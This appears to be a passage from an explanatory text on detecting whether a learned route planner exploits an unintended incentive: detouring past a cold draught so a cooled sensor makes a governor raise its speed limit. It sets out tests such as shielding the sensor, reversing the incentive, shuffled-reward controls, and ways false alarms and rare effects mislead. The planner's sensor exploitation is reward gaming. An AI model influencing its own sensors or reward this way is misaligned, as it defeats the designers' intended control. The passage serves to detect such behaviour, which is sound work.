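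The planner may take a long time to return to the direct route. When the sensor was exposed to the draught, the detour gained about 25 deliveries an hour over the direct route. With the sensor shielded, the direct route is better by only about 2, so the incentive to switch back is less than a tenth as strong. A planner that almost never tries the direct route will also get little evidence that it is now better. Krueger and colleagues warn that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, which is why they used such simple tasks. If the planner stays on the detour, the engineer should make it try both routes before concluding that the draught was irrelevant.

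Reversing the incentive can give a clearer answer than removing it. If the two routes were the same length, a shielded planner would have no reason to prefer either and might keep taking the detour because it had already learned to. The engineer could instead remove the shield and, in a simulator, reverse the governor's rule so that a cool reading lowers the speed limit. A planner that had learned the detour for its effect on the limit should now learn to avoid it. Reversing the whole reward would be less informative, because a planner rewarded for making fewer deliveries would have many other reasons to change its driving.

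Another control is to train planners on random rewards. Suppose 19 of 20 planners trained on real delivery counts settle on the detour, but only 10 of another 20 do so when the counts are shuffled between runs. The reward then explains most of the preference. If 18 of the planners trained on shuffled counts also settle on the detour, the engineer should look for a bias in the training procedure or the planner's starting weights.

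### False alarms

Two parts can change together because something else affects both. For example, a planner may take the detour only on quiet shifts, when the motor stays cool anyway. Assigning routes at random removes this problem because the workload no longer determines the route. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* makes a related distinction between information that flows from one part to another and information that two parts merely share.

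Intended control can also look suspicious. Driving the motor gently would lower the trip rate in the same test, but this effect would remain if the sensor were shielded from draughts, and a separate thermometer inside the motor would show that the motor really was cooler. An incentive diagram alone can't distinguish intended from unintended influence, because it doesn't show which paths the designer intended.

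Testing more couplings also produces more false positives. An engineer who tests 100 harmless couplings, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, should expect about five. Repeating the positive tests on new runs would eliminate most of these false positives.

### Missed influence

Rare conditions are easy to miss. If the cold store's door is open on only one run in 200, there is a 78 per cent chance that it will stay shut throughout 50 detours. The engineer would need about 600 detours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it open at least once. Opening the door on purpose would be much quicker, but the engineer has to suspect the door first. A planner that makes thousands of deliveries will almost certainly encounter the open door by chance.

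Averages can hide real effects. If a path raises the speed limit on half of the runs and lowers it equally on the other half, the average change is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend looking at the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter, because the average can be small even when the error on a few inputs is large.

Redundant paths are a problem for retraining too. If the robot can also pass a second cold door, a planner retrained with the first door shut may switch to the second. Draughts would then wrongly seem to have contributed little to the detour's benefit. Shielding the sensor blocks both draughts, so it is a better test than closing one door.

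Drawing the boundary of the automatic component in the wrong place can make every later test give the wrong answer. An engineer who examines only the governor's software will miss the draught, because it acts on the sensor, which is outside the software. The boundary of the learned subsystem matters just as much. An engineer who tested Krueger and colleagues' learners without their outer loop would have missed the behaviour that the loop favoured.
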